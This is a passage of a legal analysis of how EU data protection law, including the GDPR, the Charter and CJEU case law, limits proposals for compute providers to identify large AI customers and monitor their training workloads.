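# European data protection law as a constraint on compute monitoring

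## Compute monitoring and the European rules that govern personal data

Compute monitoring is a family of proposals under which companies that rent out processing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence would identify their large customers and keep records of how those customers use the chips. These companies, called compute providers, include cloud firms and data centre operators. The aim is to let governments know who is training the most powerful AI models. European Union data protection law bears on these proposals because records about customers are often also records about people, such as the manager who signs the contract, the engineer who logs in or the shareholder behind the company. The main texts are the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. No court or data protection authority appears to have ruled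 on compute monitoring, so any account of how these rules apply to it is inference, drawn largely from cases about telephone and internet records.

### Why compute providers

Training a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Hardware on that scale is hard to hide. A government can count chips, locate them and deny people access to them, which is much harder to do with AI's other ingredients, algorithms and data.

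Most developers cannot afford to build such a facility, so they rent from a provider, which is well placed to notice what they do there. Without the provider's help, governments depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues think those companies have growing reasons to obscure their activities. Monitoring through providers also takes less effort, because one provider typically serves several developers and can identify the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter.

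The argument is weaker where the compute provider and its customer are the same firm. Some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive arrangements with a provider. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to internal use, so that a firm could not avoid them by supplying its own compute. But a log that a company keeps about itself is a form of self-reporting, which the scheme was supposed to improve on.

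### The know-your-customer scheme and the four roles

Banks have long had to check their customers' identities and ultimate owners, and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft was among the first to suggest a similar "know your customer" (KYC) duty for compute. Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the suggestion in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wrote for the American government, and their immediate concern was a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Renting also has an advantage for the regulator, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

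Under the scheme, the government sets a threshold in FLOP, at first around the amount used for the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, and revises it as training methods improve. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts into FLOP, so they can see when a customer is getting close to the threshold. Before the customer crosses it, the provider identifies the company and the people behind it, checks the details against public registries, and asks in general terms what the compute is for. The provider then watches for use that does not fit the answer, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer who said it would only run a finished model. It also reports customers who match a government-defined "high-risk" profile and keeps a record of the compute it has granted or refused.

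The profile deserves a closer look before anyone copies it in Europe, because it relies on facts about individuals. Egan and Heim suggest factors such as owners based in a "country of concern", directors with current ties to research institutions there, and IP addresses that originate there. Some of these people will fit the profile only because of their job. Egan and Heim also want providers to share information with one another, since a customer could split one large project among several of them, much as people once split bank deposits to stay under the American reporting limit of $10,000.

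Egan and Heim argue that the approach requires no privacy trade-off, because the provider already has the usage figures and does not need to look at the customer's code or data. Their argument shows that the scheme can protect trade secrets, but not that a provider may use figures it collected for billing to screen customers for a government, which EU law treats as a separate question with its own test. The threshold limits who must go through an identity check, but the provider still has to keep counting everyone's usage to find those customers.

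A year later the proposal had grown. Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles:

- As securers, they protect models and confidential data from theft.
- As record keepers, they collect and store information about customers and their use of the infrastructure, for policy statistics, for linking usage to real companies and for investigations after an incident.
- As verifiers, they actively check who a customer is and whether its workload matches what it has declared.
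- As enforcers, they restrict or refuse compute to customers who break the rules.

The paper treats reporting to the state as a further step, separate from the four. In many cases the provider would keep the records and hand them over only under an existing legal power, such as a warrant, but a regulator might want routine reports on very large training runs. The distinction matters in Europe because storing data and giving an authority access to them are separate interferences, and each needs its own justification. One precedent that Heim and colleagues cite for their record-keeping duty, the rules that make telecoms companies retain customer data, is less helpful there because the Court of Justice struck down the EU's own version of those rules in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

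Verification involves two technical tasks. "Compute accounting" estimates how much computation a customer has used. In its simplest form the estimate is

C = N × P × u × t

where N is the number of chips, P the peak number of operations each can perform per second, u the fraction of that peak the customer is likely to reach, and t the time in seconds. Billing records supply N and t, and the type of chip gives P. The result is a ceiling for any single workload, since the customer may have run ten small jobs and no large one. A closer estimate needs measurements from the machines, such as counters on the chips, traffic between them, or power draw.

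"Workload classification" is meant to distinguish the ten small jobs from the large one. Large training runs are recognisable because they use very many chips under steady load, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little contact with the outside internet. Classifiers distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this result because researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and because even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

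### What providers would record

The table combines fields from the two papers and covers both customer identity and workload telemetry (technical records of how customers use rented chips). The details of company officers and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company) come from Egan and Heim, and most of the rest come from Heim and colleagues.

| Group | Field | Does the provider already hold it? |
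|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card or bank details, tax identifier | Yes, largely for billing |
| Customer identity | E-mail address, phone number, user name, identity document | Usually, for the account |
| Customer identity | IP address, time and place of access, device, language, cookies | Usually, from running the service |
| Customer identity | Proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, senior managers, board | In part; the customer has the rest ready for its bank |
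| Customer identity | Birth date and place, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and beneficial owners | Probably not; the customer has it ready for its bank |
| Workload telemetry | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing |
| Workload telemetry | Data flowing into and out of the cluster | Yes; some providers bill for it |
| Workload telemetry | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
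| Workload telemetry | Use of each chip's cores and memory | At some providers |
| Workload telemetry | Code, training data, model settings | No |

The evidence for the last column is decent but limited. Heim and colleagues relied on public information, the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and interviews with commercial providers. Six of those interviews covered the machine-level data. Smaller European operators may keep different data.

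The billing records cover the simplest form of compute accounting, so a rule that depended only on whether a customer could have crossed a threshold would need little new telemetry. Most of the new collection is at the two ends of the table: private details of owners and key staff at one end, and code and training data at the other. Heim and colleagues do not want providers to inspect code or training data at all. They hope instead for "confidential computing", in which the chip confirms some property of a workload and discloses nothing else, though developers have yet to prove the technique in production for this use.

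Heim and colleagues observe that the GDPR protects natural persons and places comparatively few limits on data about companies, and that frontier AI involves only a handful of companies. Both points are fair, but the list of data to be collected includes the home addresses of beneficial owners and the IP addresses of engineers, which are data about natural persons.

### What EU law asks of compute providers today

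Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the model's provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The firm that rented out the chips does not have to notify the Commission.

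The European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the one in the 2023 American executive order, which Heim and colleagues took as their case study. By their estimate, scaled down, about 6,000 H100 chips could reach the European threshold in 90 days, so a European KYC rule that used it would cover more customers than were considered in the American debate. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and can designate a model that nobody has notified, but it has no regular source of information from the data centre to check the developer's account against. Heim and colleagues criticised the draft Act for the same gap.

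The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, deals directly with cloud companies and data centres, but no recital or article obliges a provider to establish who its customers are or to report what they run. The proposal aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to move sensitive public services onto clouds that foreign governments cannot reach.

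Three of its provisions come close to compute monitoring. Article 15 has the Commission monitor the total compute available in the Union, the total demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between them. Article 26 lets national authorities demand information from cloud companies about suspected infringements, but only where they need it to decide which services to recognise as "sovereign". Article 29(8) is the most loosely worded. It allows the Commission to ask cloud companies for "all the necessary information", but its stated purpose is to help the Commission write the method by which public bodies assess the risks of their own cloud use. A request for the names of a provider's largest AI customers would be hard to justify for that purpose.

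European data centres already report to the authorities on one matter, energy. Operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must file figures on power use, data traffic and the volume of data they store and process. These figures describe the facility, not its customers, so compute KYC in Europe would need a new statute or an amendment to the June proposal. The European Commission assessed that proposal against the right to data protection, but the assessment concerns safeguards for data in sovereign clouds. An amendment requiring providers to identify their customers would need its own assessment.

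### The layers of European law

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks highest among EU data protection rules, with the same legal force as the EU treaties. Article 7 protects private life and communications. Article 8 protects personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, and requires an independent authority to supervise compliance. The Charter binds the EU's institutions in everything they do, and the member states whenever they implement EU law.

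Three pieces of ordinary legislation, equal in formal rank, sit beneath it. The GDPR is the general law and applies directly in every member state. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 adds special rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications, including traffic and location data (who communicated with whom, when, how and from where), and takes precedence over the GDPR on the points it covers. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 replaces the GDPR when police, prosecutors and similar authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Member states implement both directives through national statutes.

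An EU regulation on compute monitoring would rank equally with the GDPR and could set special rules alongside it, but it would still have to comply with the Charter. A national law would have to comply with both the GDPR and the Charter.

Most of the detail is in the GDPR. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles them on the controller's instructions. Article 5 sets out the principles:

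- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs one of six legal grounds, deals fairly with people and tells them what it is doing.
- Purpose limitation: data collected for one stated purpose may not serve an incompatible one.
- Data minimisation: the controller collects only what the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: the controller keeps data correct and up to date.
- Storage limitation: data that identify people may last only as long as the purpose needs them.
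- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller guards data against loss, leaks and misuse.
- Accountability: the controller must be able to prove that it does all of this.

A law that compels providers to collect personal data also limits the rights in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, and Article 52(1) sets the conditions for any such limit. A law must provide for the limit, and the Court of Justice expects that law to define how far the interference goes. The limit must leave the essence of the right intact. It must genuinely serve an aim of general interest recognised by the Union, or protect the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a measure fails if a less intrusive one would work as well or if the burden on people outweighs the gain.

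The aim of compute monitoring is probably easy to justify, since public security is an accepted aim. Necessity looks harder to show, because the legislature would have to explain why it needs each field in the table, which customers it needs the data for, and why billing records alone would not be enough.

Enforcement is mostly national. Each member state has an independent data protection authority that can inspect a company, order it to stop processing, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, issues guidance and settles disputes between them. If the Commission received the logs, a separate regulation for EU institutions would govern what it did with them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would supervise it. People can also go to court. A national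 judge must set aside a national law that conflicts with the Charter or the GDPR, but only the Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid.

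## Deciding which customer and workload records are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so anyone assessing a compute monitoring rule must first determine which records qualify. Many do not, because most large compute customers are companies. Recital 14, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, excludes data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. A record that a company rented 6,000 chips for 90 days is data about that company, so the GDPR does not stop a provider from keeping it or a government from asking for it.

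But records about companies also contain information about people, such as signatories, account administrators, researchers and owners. The classification below is inferred from cases about other kinds of records.

### The people behind a corporate customer

The Czech Supreme Administrative Court was inclined to think that Recital 14 also covers people whose names appear only because they act for a company, in *L.H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), case C-710/23. An applicant had asked the Czech health ministry who signed its contracts for COVID-19 tests and the accompanying certificates. The ministry released the certificates but blacked out the signatories' names, signatures and positions.

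The Court of Justice held that the names and signatures were personal data, even if they were disclosed only to show who could act for the company. It did not matter that the signatories had supplied them in the course of their work. Recital 14 mentions the name and contact details of the legal person, and the Court declined to extend those words to its representatives.

The Court left the Czech judges to check whether each of the remaining contact details was linked to an identifiable person. Under that test, the GDPR covers an e-mail address that contains an engineer's name, but probably not a shared billing mailbox.

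Information can be linked to a person by its content, its purpose or its effect. The software that allocates a cluster's chips normally logs which user account started each job, and when. The content of an entry showing that an account launched a run at 2 a.m. on a Sunday is mostly about machines. But if an investigator uses the entry to find out what a particular engineer was doing that night, that purpose links it to the engineer as well.

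Beneficial owners are individuals by definition, so their birth dates and home addresses are personal data whoever holds them. Sole traders are easier to overlook. Recital 14 of the GDPR excludes businesses "established as legal persons", but that exclusion doesn't cover a consultant who rents chips in their own name, so the consultant's invoices and chip-hours are also personal data.

Few sole traders will ever approach the thresholds under discussion. Running 6,000 chips for 90 days takes about 13 million chip-hours, which would cost about $26 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. But the provider counts everyone's usage, including that of sole traders and individual researchers, even if nobody ever reports them.

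### When a log entry identifies someone

A person's name is clearly personal data. Much of a log consists of numbers, though, and whether a number is personal data depends on who could work out whose it is. The leading case is *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), C-582/14, which the Court decided under the GDPR's predecessor, a directive with a very similar definition of personal data.

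Patrick Breyer visited websites run by German federal institutions. Most of these sites kept log files to fend off attacks and help prosecute attackers. The files recorded the page requested, any search terms, the time, the amount of data transferred and the visitor's IP address. The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed with each new connection. Only Breyer's internet provider could identify which subscriber had used one at a given moment.

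The German courts could choose between two theories. Under the "objective" theory, an IP address is personal data for everyone if anyone can identify the user. Under the "relative" theory, it is personal data for the internet provider, which has the subscriber list, but not for a website operator that could not get the name without disproportionate effort.

The Court of Justice adopted neither approach in full. According to its press release on *Breyer* (2016), a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor using information held by the internet provider. A means of identification does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, because the law prohibits it or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. Later cases repeat this limit.

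A compute provider is rarely in the website operator's position, because it issues the user names and usually has an e-mail address or an identity document to go with them. The case is harder when a corporate customer gives its staff logins such as "team-07" and keeps the list of who uses which to itself. Whether the logs of those accounts are personal data for the provider depends on whether it could lawfully obtain the list.

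If a KYC law entitles a provider to demand the names of the people who operate an account, the provider gains a legal means of identifying them that it previously lacked. Logs that were not personal data may then become personal data, even if the legislature did not intend this, and the provider would have to handle them in line with all the duties that data protection law imposes.

### Coded telemetry in a regulator's hands

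A provider might try to avoid sharing personal data by replacing names with codes before the records leave its hands. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Someone can still attribute the data to a person, but only with additional information, which the provider must store separately and protect. The Court of Justice considered the effect of pseudonymisation in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), C-413/23 P. The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the Court reads the same way as the GDPR.

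In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the transfer of Banco Popular to Banco Santander. It later invited Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation, and 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments. The Board gave each comment a random 33-digit code, removed duplicates and passed 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Only the Board could connect a code to a name. Several participants complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed.

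The Supervisor argued that coded data are personal data for everybody as long as a key exists. Otherwise, he warned, organisations could take data outside the law simply by coding them and passing them on. The Court rejected the general claim. The comments were still personal data for the Board, which had the key, but coding could make them non-personal for Deloitte if Deloitte could neither undo the coding while the data were under its control nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, treats the judgment as explicit confirmation of the relative approach.

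The Court partly sided with the Supervisor. If a recipient passes coded data to a third party that may be able to identify people, the data count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the third party then does with them.

Suppose a compute provider sends a regulator monthly telemetry in which account codes replace names. If each code stands for a corporate customer, most of the file is data about companies, and decoding it would not reveal a person. But entries whose codes stand for individual logins or sole traders remain personal data for the provider, which has the key.

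The regulator will struggle to meet the first condition. Deloitte was a contractor with no apparent power to make the Board hand over the key, whereas regulators can usually order companies to produce information. A regulator with that power has legal means of identification, as in *Breyer*, so the file is probably personal data on arrival, even if the regulator never asks for a name. The Supervisor claimed in *EDPS v SRB* that the mere existence of a legal channel is enough, but the Court decided the case on narrower grounds. A regulator that could obtain the key only after a serious incident, and with a judge's permission, might still argue that identification is not reasonably likely.

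The second condition may be even harder to meet, because under the KYC proposals the same regulator could also receive the names of a customer's key staff. With those names, the login times and the places of access, it may be able to match many of the codes to people itself. Coding does little to conceal identities from a recipient that also holds the identifying records.

A legislature could deny the regulator the key that links codes to identities, forbid it to re-identify anyone, and have another body hold the identity files. But if the codes also hid the companies, the regulator could count large training runs but not tell who ran them, which is most of what it wants to know. It seems better to leave out individuals and name the companies. With a monthly total for each named company, the regulator could see who is training large models, and the totals would contain no personal data unless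 a customer was a sole trader.

Replacing identifiers with codes also does not release the provider from its duty to inform people. The Court held in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty arises when the controller collects the data from the person, whether or not they will be personal data for the eventual recipient. A provider that plans to send a regulator routine reports drawn from personal data should therefore name the regulator in its privacy notice, even if the regulator will see only codes. The provider does not have to name an authority that requests data for a particular inquiry, because the definition of "recipient" excludes such authorities.

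The table applies these rules to the fields that the compute proposals would have providers record.

| Field | Personal data for the provider? | Personal data for a regulator? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name, registered office, tax identifier | No | No | Recital 14 excludes them, but a sole trader's details are personal |
| Billing address, card or bank details | Only if they belong to an individual | Same | A researcher's own card is not company data |
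| Names, positions and signatures of directors, managers and signatories | Yes | Yes | *L.H.* covers people who act for a company |
| Identity documents; birth details, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and owners | Yes | Yes | They describe a named individual |
| E-mail address, phone number | Yes, if linked to a particular person | Same | A shared mailbox or switchboard may fall outside |
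| User name, and job log entries under it | Yes, if the provider knows the user or can lawfully find out | Yes, if it can get the key or match the codes | *Breyer* for the provider, *EDPS v SRB* for the regulator |
| IP address, time and place of access, device, language, cookies | Usually, because they are attached to an account | Yes, if it can get the key or match the codes | Same |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use, totalled by company | No | No | They describe the company, unless it is a sole trader |
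| Data flows, power draw, traffic between machines, use of cores and memory | Only if tied to an individual's job | Only if it can trace the job to that individual | Readings for a whole cluster point to nobody |
| Code, training data, model settings | Often | Often, if it received them | Training data can contain names, photographs and messages of outsiders |

Most of the records that are not personal data are the billing and machine data used for compute accounting, while most of those that clearly are personal data come from identity checks. Telemetry becomes a data protection problem mainly when a provider records it for each user, a choice that the drafter of a rule can influence.

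### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may yet change the definition of personal data on which these answers depend. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under its version of Article 4(1), information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission specify, after consulting the European Data Protection Board, when coded data fall outside the GDPR. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) that the Commission said it was taking account of *EDPS v SRB*.

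Governments disagreed about the change. Germany welcomed its aim in *German Proposal on Drafting Language* (2026) and called it crucial to write the Court's relative approach into the law. The Board and the Supervisor objected in a joint opinion in February 2026, and the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Berjon objected on security grounds in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), arguing that large categories of advertising data would formally cease to be personal and that hostile intelligence services already use such data to track soldiers and politicians.

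The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the new definition from its drafts in February. Digital rights campaigners at EDRi welcomed the deletion in their *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

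Deleting the test from the article may change little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favoured the Commission's version, found the substance of the test in Recital 27a of the Council's text. Under that recital, organisations assess identifiability by their own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, though, and are not bound by them as they are by its articles.

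Earlier drafts show the Council's thinking on pseudonymisation. An April note from the Council of the EU describes a new Article 29a that would move part of the identifiability test from the recitals into the binding text. The article would also ask the Board for an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that by June the presidency had added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party that can identify the people concerned, as a compute regulator with investigative powers can.

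Parliament had not settled its position by 22 October, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules, and the campaign group noyb analysed these amendments in *Ranking* (2026). Heads of government had asked for a final deal on the package by the end of 2026.

The outcome of this dispute may matter less for compute monitoring than it seems, because a regulator that can demand the key to coded records has the means to identify people under either text. The Commission's version would mainly give certainty to recipients that cannot demand the key, such as a university studying coded telemetry.

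### What protection companies have

Records about companies can fall outside the GDPR and still engage the Charter. *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), C-92/09, concerned EU rules that required publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients and the sums they received. The Court of Justice held that a legal person can invoke Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter against such publication only in so far as its official name identifies one or more natural persons. The Schecke partnership qualified because it was named after its partners. Most AI developers could not make the same argument, but a company named after its founder might.

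Companies have stronger protection when an authority orders them to hand over information. In *État luxembourgeois* (2020), C-245/19, Luxembourg law let the tax authority demand information from a company or a bank and fine it for refusing, but gave the recipient no way to challenge the order in court. The Court held that this breached the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. It relied on a general principle of EU law that protects both natural and legal persons against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities in their private activities.

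A compute provider ordered to produce customer logs would be in much the same position as the Luxembourg bank. If a statute imposed a fine for refusing, the provider would probably have the right to challenge the order before a judge, even if the logs contained only company names and chip-hours.

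## Finding a lawful basis for the collection

A compute provider that records personal data needs at least one of the six grounds in Article 6 GDPR. The GDPR does not rank them, but the provider has to choose a ground for each purpose before it collects anything. A ground for keeping an engineer's login times to run the service therefore does not cover keeping them to look for frontier training runs.

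The leading judgment is *Meta Platforms and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), C-252/21, in which the Court of Justice considered all six grounds in Article 6. Germany's competition authority had objected to the way Meta gathered data about Facebook's users from its other services and from outside websites, and linked the data to their Facebook accounts. The Court treated the list of grounds as exhaustive, read every ground except consent narrowly, and put the burden of proof on the controller. The case concerned a social network, so applying the judgment to compute monitoring is an inference.

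### Consent, contract and vital interests

Consent must come from the person the data describes. A company that signs a cloud contract cannot consent on behalf of its engineers or shareholders. An engineer whose employer runs everything on one cluster has little real choice, and consent without a real choice is not valid.

Under *Meta Platforms*, a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its users must be able to refuse a particular use of their data and still get an equivalent service, for a fee if necessary. A dominant provider that relied on consent might therefore have to offer unmonitored compute to anyone who asked for it, which would include the customers governments most want to find.

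The contract ground, Article 6(1)(b), covers only contracts to which the person is a party. It can support a sole trader's invoices, but not records about a corporate customer's staff, because the contract is with their employer. Even for a sole trader, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to what the contract is for. The Court doubted that personalised content passed this test, since Facebook could offer its network without it, and held that mentioning a use in the contract makes no difference. A provider has to count hours to bill for chips, but it can rent them out without monitoring for large training runs, so mentioning that monitoring in the terms of service would not make it indispensable.

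Article 6(1)(d) allows processing to protect someone's life, but the Court tied this ground to specific situations such as epidemics and natural disasters. It held that an essentially commercial operator like Meta cannot invoke the ground in a purely abstract and preventive way. The ground therefore probably does not cover searching everyone's usage for a model that might one day be dangerous, even if the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI.

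### Legal obligation and public task

A legal obligation (Article 6(1)(c)) is the most secure ground for compute monitoring. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must be laid down by EU law or by national law to which the provider is subject. That law must fix the purpose of the processing, meet an objective of public interest and be proportionate to its aim. It may also specify the types of data, the people concerned, the recipients and the storage period. In *Meta Platforms* the Court added that the processing must go no further than is strictly necessary, so a provider cannot rely on a statute to justify collecting birth dates that the statute does not require.

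The law need not be an act of parliament, but under Recital 41 it should be clear, precise and foreseeable in its effects. A voluntary code or a letter from a minister would not qualify, because the company can decline without breaking the law. An order under foreign law alone would not qualify either, because Article 6(3) covers only the law of the Union and its member states.

The statute must also order providers to collect the records, because a power to request them is not enough. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have providers keep records and hand them over only under a warrant. The German judges in *Meta Platforms* had asked whether a company could justify its data collection by the need to answer legitimate requests from authorities. The Court told them to check whether Meta was legally obliged to collect and store data preventively for that purpose. A warrant can therefore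 justify handing over records a provider already has, but not collecting them in the first place.

No EU statute yet does this for compute. A member state could legislate alone, but a provider with data centres in several countries might then face several sets of duties.

The public task ground in Article 6(1)(e) suits the regulator that receives the records. The regulator cannot rely on legitimate interests, because Article 6 does not let public authorities use that ground when performing their tasks. The public task ground suits the provider less well, since the Court thought it unlikely that anyone had entrusted Meta, a commercial company, with a public task such as promoting "safety, integrity and security".

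A statute could entrust compute providers with a public task, but it would have to meet the same Article 6(3) conditions as a statute imposing a legal obligation. Article 21 also lets people object to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. People have no such right when the processing is based on a legal obligation, so a legislature that wants complete records has good reason to impose one.

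### Monitoring without a statute

A lawful basis is hardest to find when monitoring is voluntary. A provider might decide to look for frontier training runs because it takes the risks seriously or expects a law soon. Its only realistic basis is legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which has three conditions. The provider or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

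*Meta Platforms* creates a serious obstacle at the first condition. The German judges listed several aims, including sharing information with law-enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crime. The Court held that this cannot in principle be a legitimate interest of a private company like Meta, because it is unrelated to the company's economic and commercial activity. The aim can, however, justify processing where a legal obligation makes it necessary. A provider that logs workloads to help the government find undeclared training runs seems to be in the same position as Meta.

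The provider might argue that the words "in principle" allow exceptions, and that the use of its own chips is part of its business. This argument works only if the provider has an interest in the monitoring beyond helping the authorities, since Facebook could have said the same about crimes committed on Facebook.

#### Interests of the provider's own

A provider's interest in monitoring will often count as legitimate. In *Meta Platforms* the Court accepted network security as a legitimate interest, though it told the German judges to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to protect Facebook. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) goes further in the provider's favour. In its *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024), it recognises that a service provider may have a legitimate business interest in ensuring that customers do not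 misuse its service. The EDPB still listed the guidelines as a consultation version in May 2026.

The interest does not need a basis in statute. In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), C-621/22, a case about a Dutch tennis federation that sold members' details to its sponsors, the Court accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not contrary to the law. According to EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, the EDPB's guidelines are narrower because they follow *Meta Platforms* in tying a controller's interest to its actual activities. A compute provider's interest in keeping out hackers and customers who use stolen credit cards meets both tests.

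National authorities have been fairly generous to companies that police their own services. In *One-stop-shop Case Digest*, McIntyre (2026) reviewed 62 decisions in cross-border cases and five binding EDPB decisions. In almost every case, the authorities accepted that the interest was legitimate, including an interest in keeping banned users from returning. They let a music streaming service and a photo library keep scrambled card details or e-mail addresses to stop people from taking repeated free trials. A compute provider that checks whether several accounts belong to one customer is doing something similar, and Egan and Heim expect that providers already do this to enforce their terms.

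The case in McIntyre's digest most similar to workload classification involves electric scooters that measured the rider's weight on each trip. If the weight was more than 1.4 times the rider's median, the company sent a warning about carrying a passenger. The Estonian authority accepted this because riders could expect the company to enforce its rule, weighing them was less intrusive than filming them, and the warning did not stop the scooter. A provider that compares a customer's chip usage with the customer's declared purpose could make the same argument, although an automatic suspension would be harder to defend than a warning.

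#### Borrowing the public's interest

The provider's case is weaker if it relies on the interests of society at large. The EDPB gives the example of a neighbourhood watch group that wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society", and considers that interest too vague to assess. "AI safety" in a privacy notice would probably fail for the same reason. The EDPB also requires an interest to be real and present. A newspaper that builds a database of former subscribers in case it launches a new magazine has no such interest. By analogy, a provider that stores logs in case Parliament one day requires them has none either.

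Article 6(1)(f) allows a company to pursue the interests of a third party, but the EDPB limits this to specific third parties and leaves the interests of the wider community mainly to grounds that require legislation. McIntyre describes how the Bavarian authority applied this limit to Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to build an identity network. The authority held that a private operator could not claim the privacy of internet users in general as its own interest.

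The Swedish authority was more receptive to Flightradar, a website that tracks aircraft. It accepted the users' interest in following air traffic, and gave weight to public benefits such as accident investigations. But it appears to have disregarded the site's usefulness to the police, citing *Meta Platforms*. So a public benefit can strengthen an interest that a company or its users already have.

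The provider also cannot easily name the regulator as the third party whose legitimate interests it relies on. A Dutch court in Noord-Nederland considered the case of a woman who streamed village scenes from cameras that the municipality had subsidised and used to monitor a bridge. The court found it illogical for her to rely on the municipality's interest when the municipality could not rely on legitimate interests itself. The judgment binds only the parties to the case, but its reasoning is persuasive.

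A provider could also write the public's interest into its own terms, for example by forbidding customers to exceed 10^25 FLOP unless they show that they have notified the Commission, and then monitor usage to enforce the rule. This approach has some merit, since few providers would want to be known as the place where somebody trained an illegal model. But the EDPB warns against using legitimate interests to get around legal requirements, and a court would probably look at how the provider uses the results. If it suspends customers who break the rule, it is enforcing its contract, but if the rule mainly produces a monthly report for a ministry, the provider is collecting data for the state without a statute that authorizes it.

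A provider may, however, report signs of a crime that it comes across while running its service, because Recital 50 of the GDPR treats reporting in individual cases as a legitimate interest. The EDPB gives the example of a company that suffers a cyberattack and gives the attackers' IP addresses to the police. The EDPB contrasts this with general, preventive collection for systematic reporting, which the recital does not cover.

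#### Necessity and expectations

A genuine interest must also meet the other two conditions, and many companies fail at this step. The French data protection authority found that a car rental firm went too far by recording each car's position every 500 metres and keeping the data for three years after the customer's last activity. It reached the same conclusion about a scooter company that logged locations every 30 seconds and stored them for two years. Managing theft was a legitimate aim in both cases but did not require that much data.

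Compute providers have particular difficulty showing that collecting personal data is necessary, because company-level usage totals already reveal most large training runs. The provider would have to explain why it also needs to know which engineer started which job. Counting FLOP doesn't require that information, but security might, since a compromised account belongs to a specific person.

The balancing test also considers what people can reasonably expect. Engineers surely expect a cloud company to log access for security, but they may not expect it to search their working patterns for signs of an undeclared model. McIntyre's digest contains no decisions on employee monitoring, the closest parallel, so the authorities' leniency towards anti-fraud measures may not extend this far. In the cases the digest does cover, companies that had not assessed their interests before they started almost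 always lost, so a provider should write its assessment before it begins monitoring.

### The provider as controller and as processor

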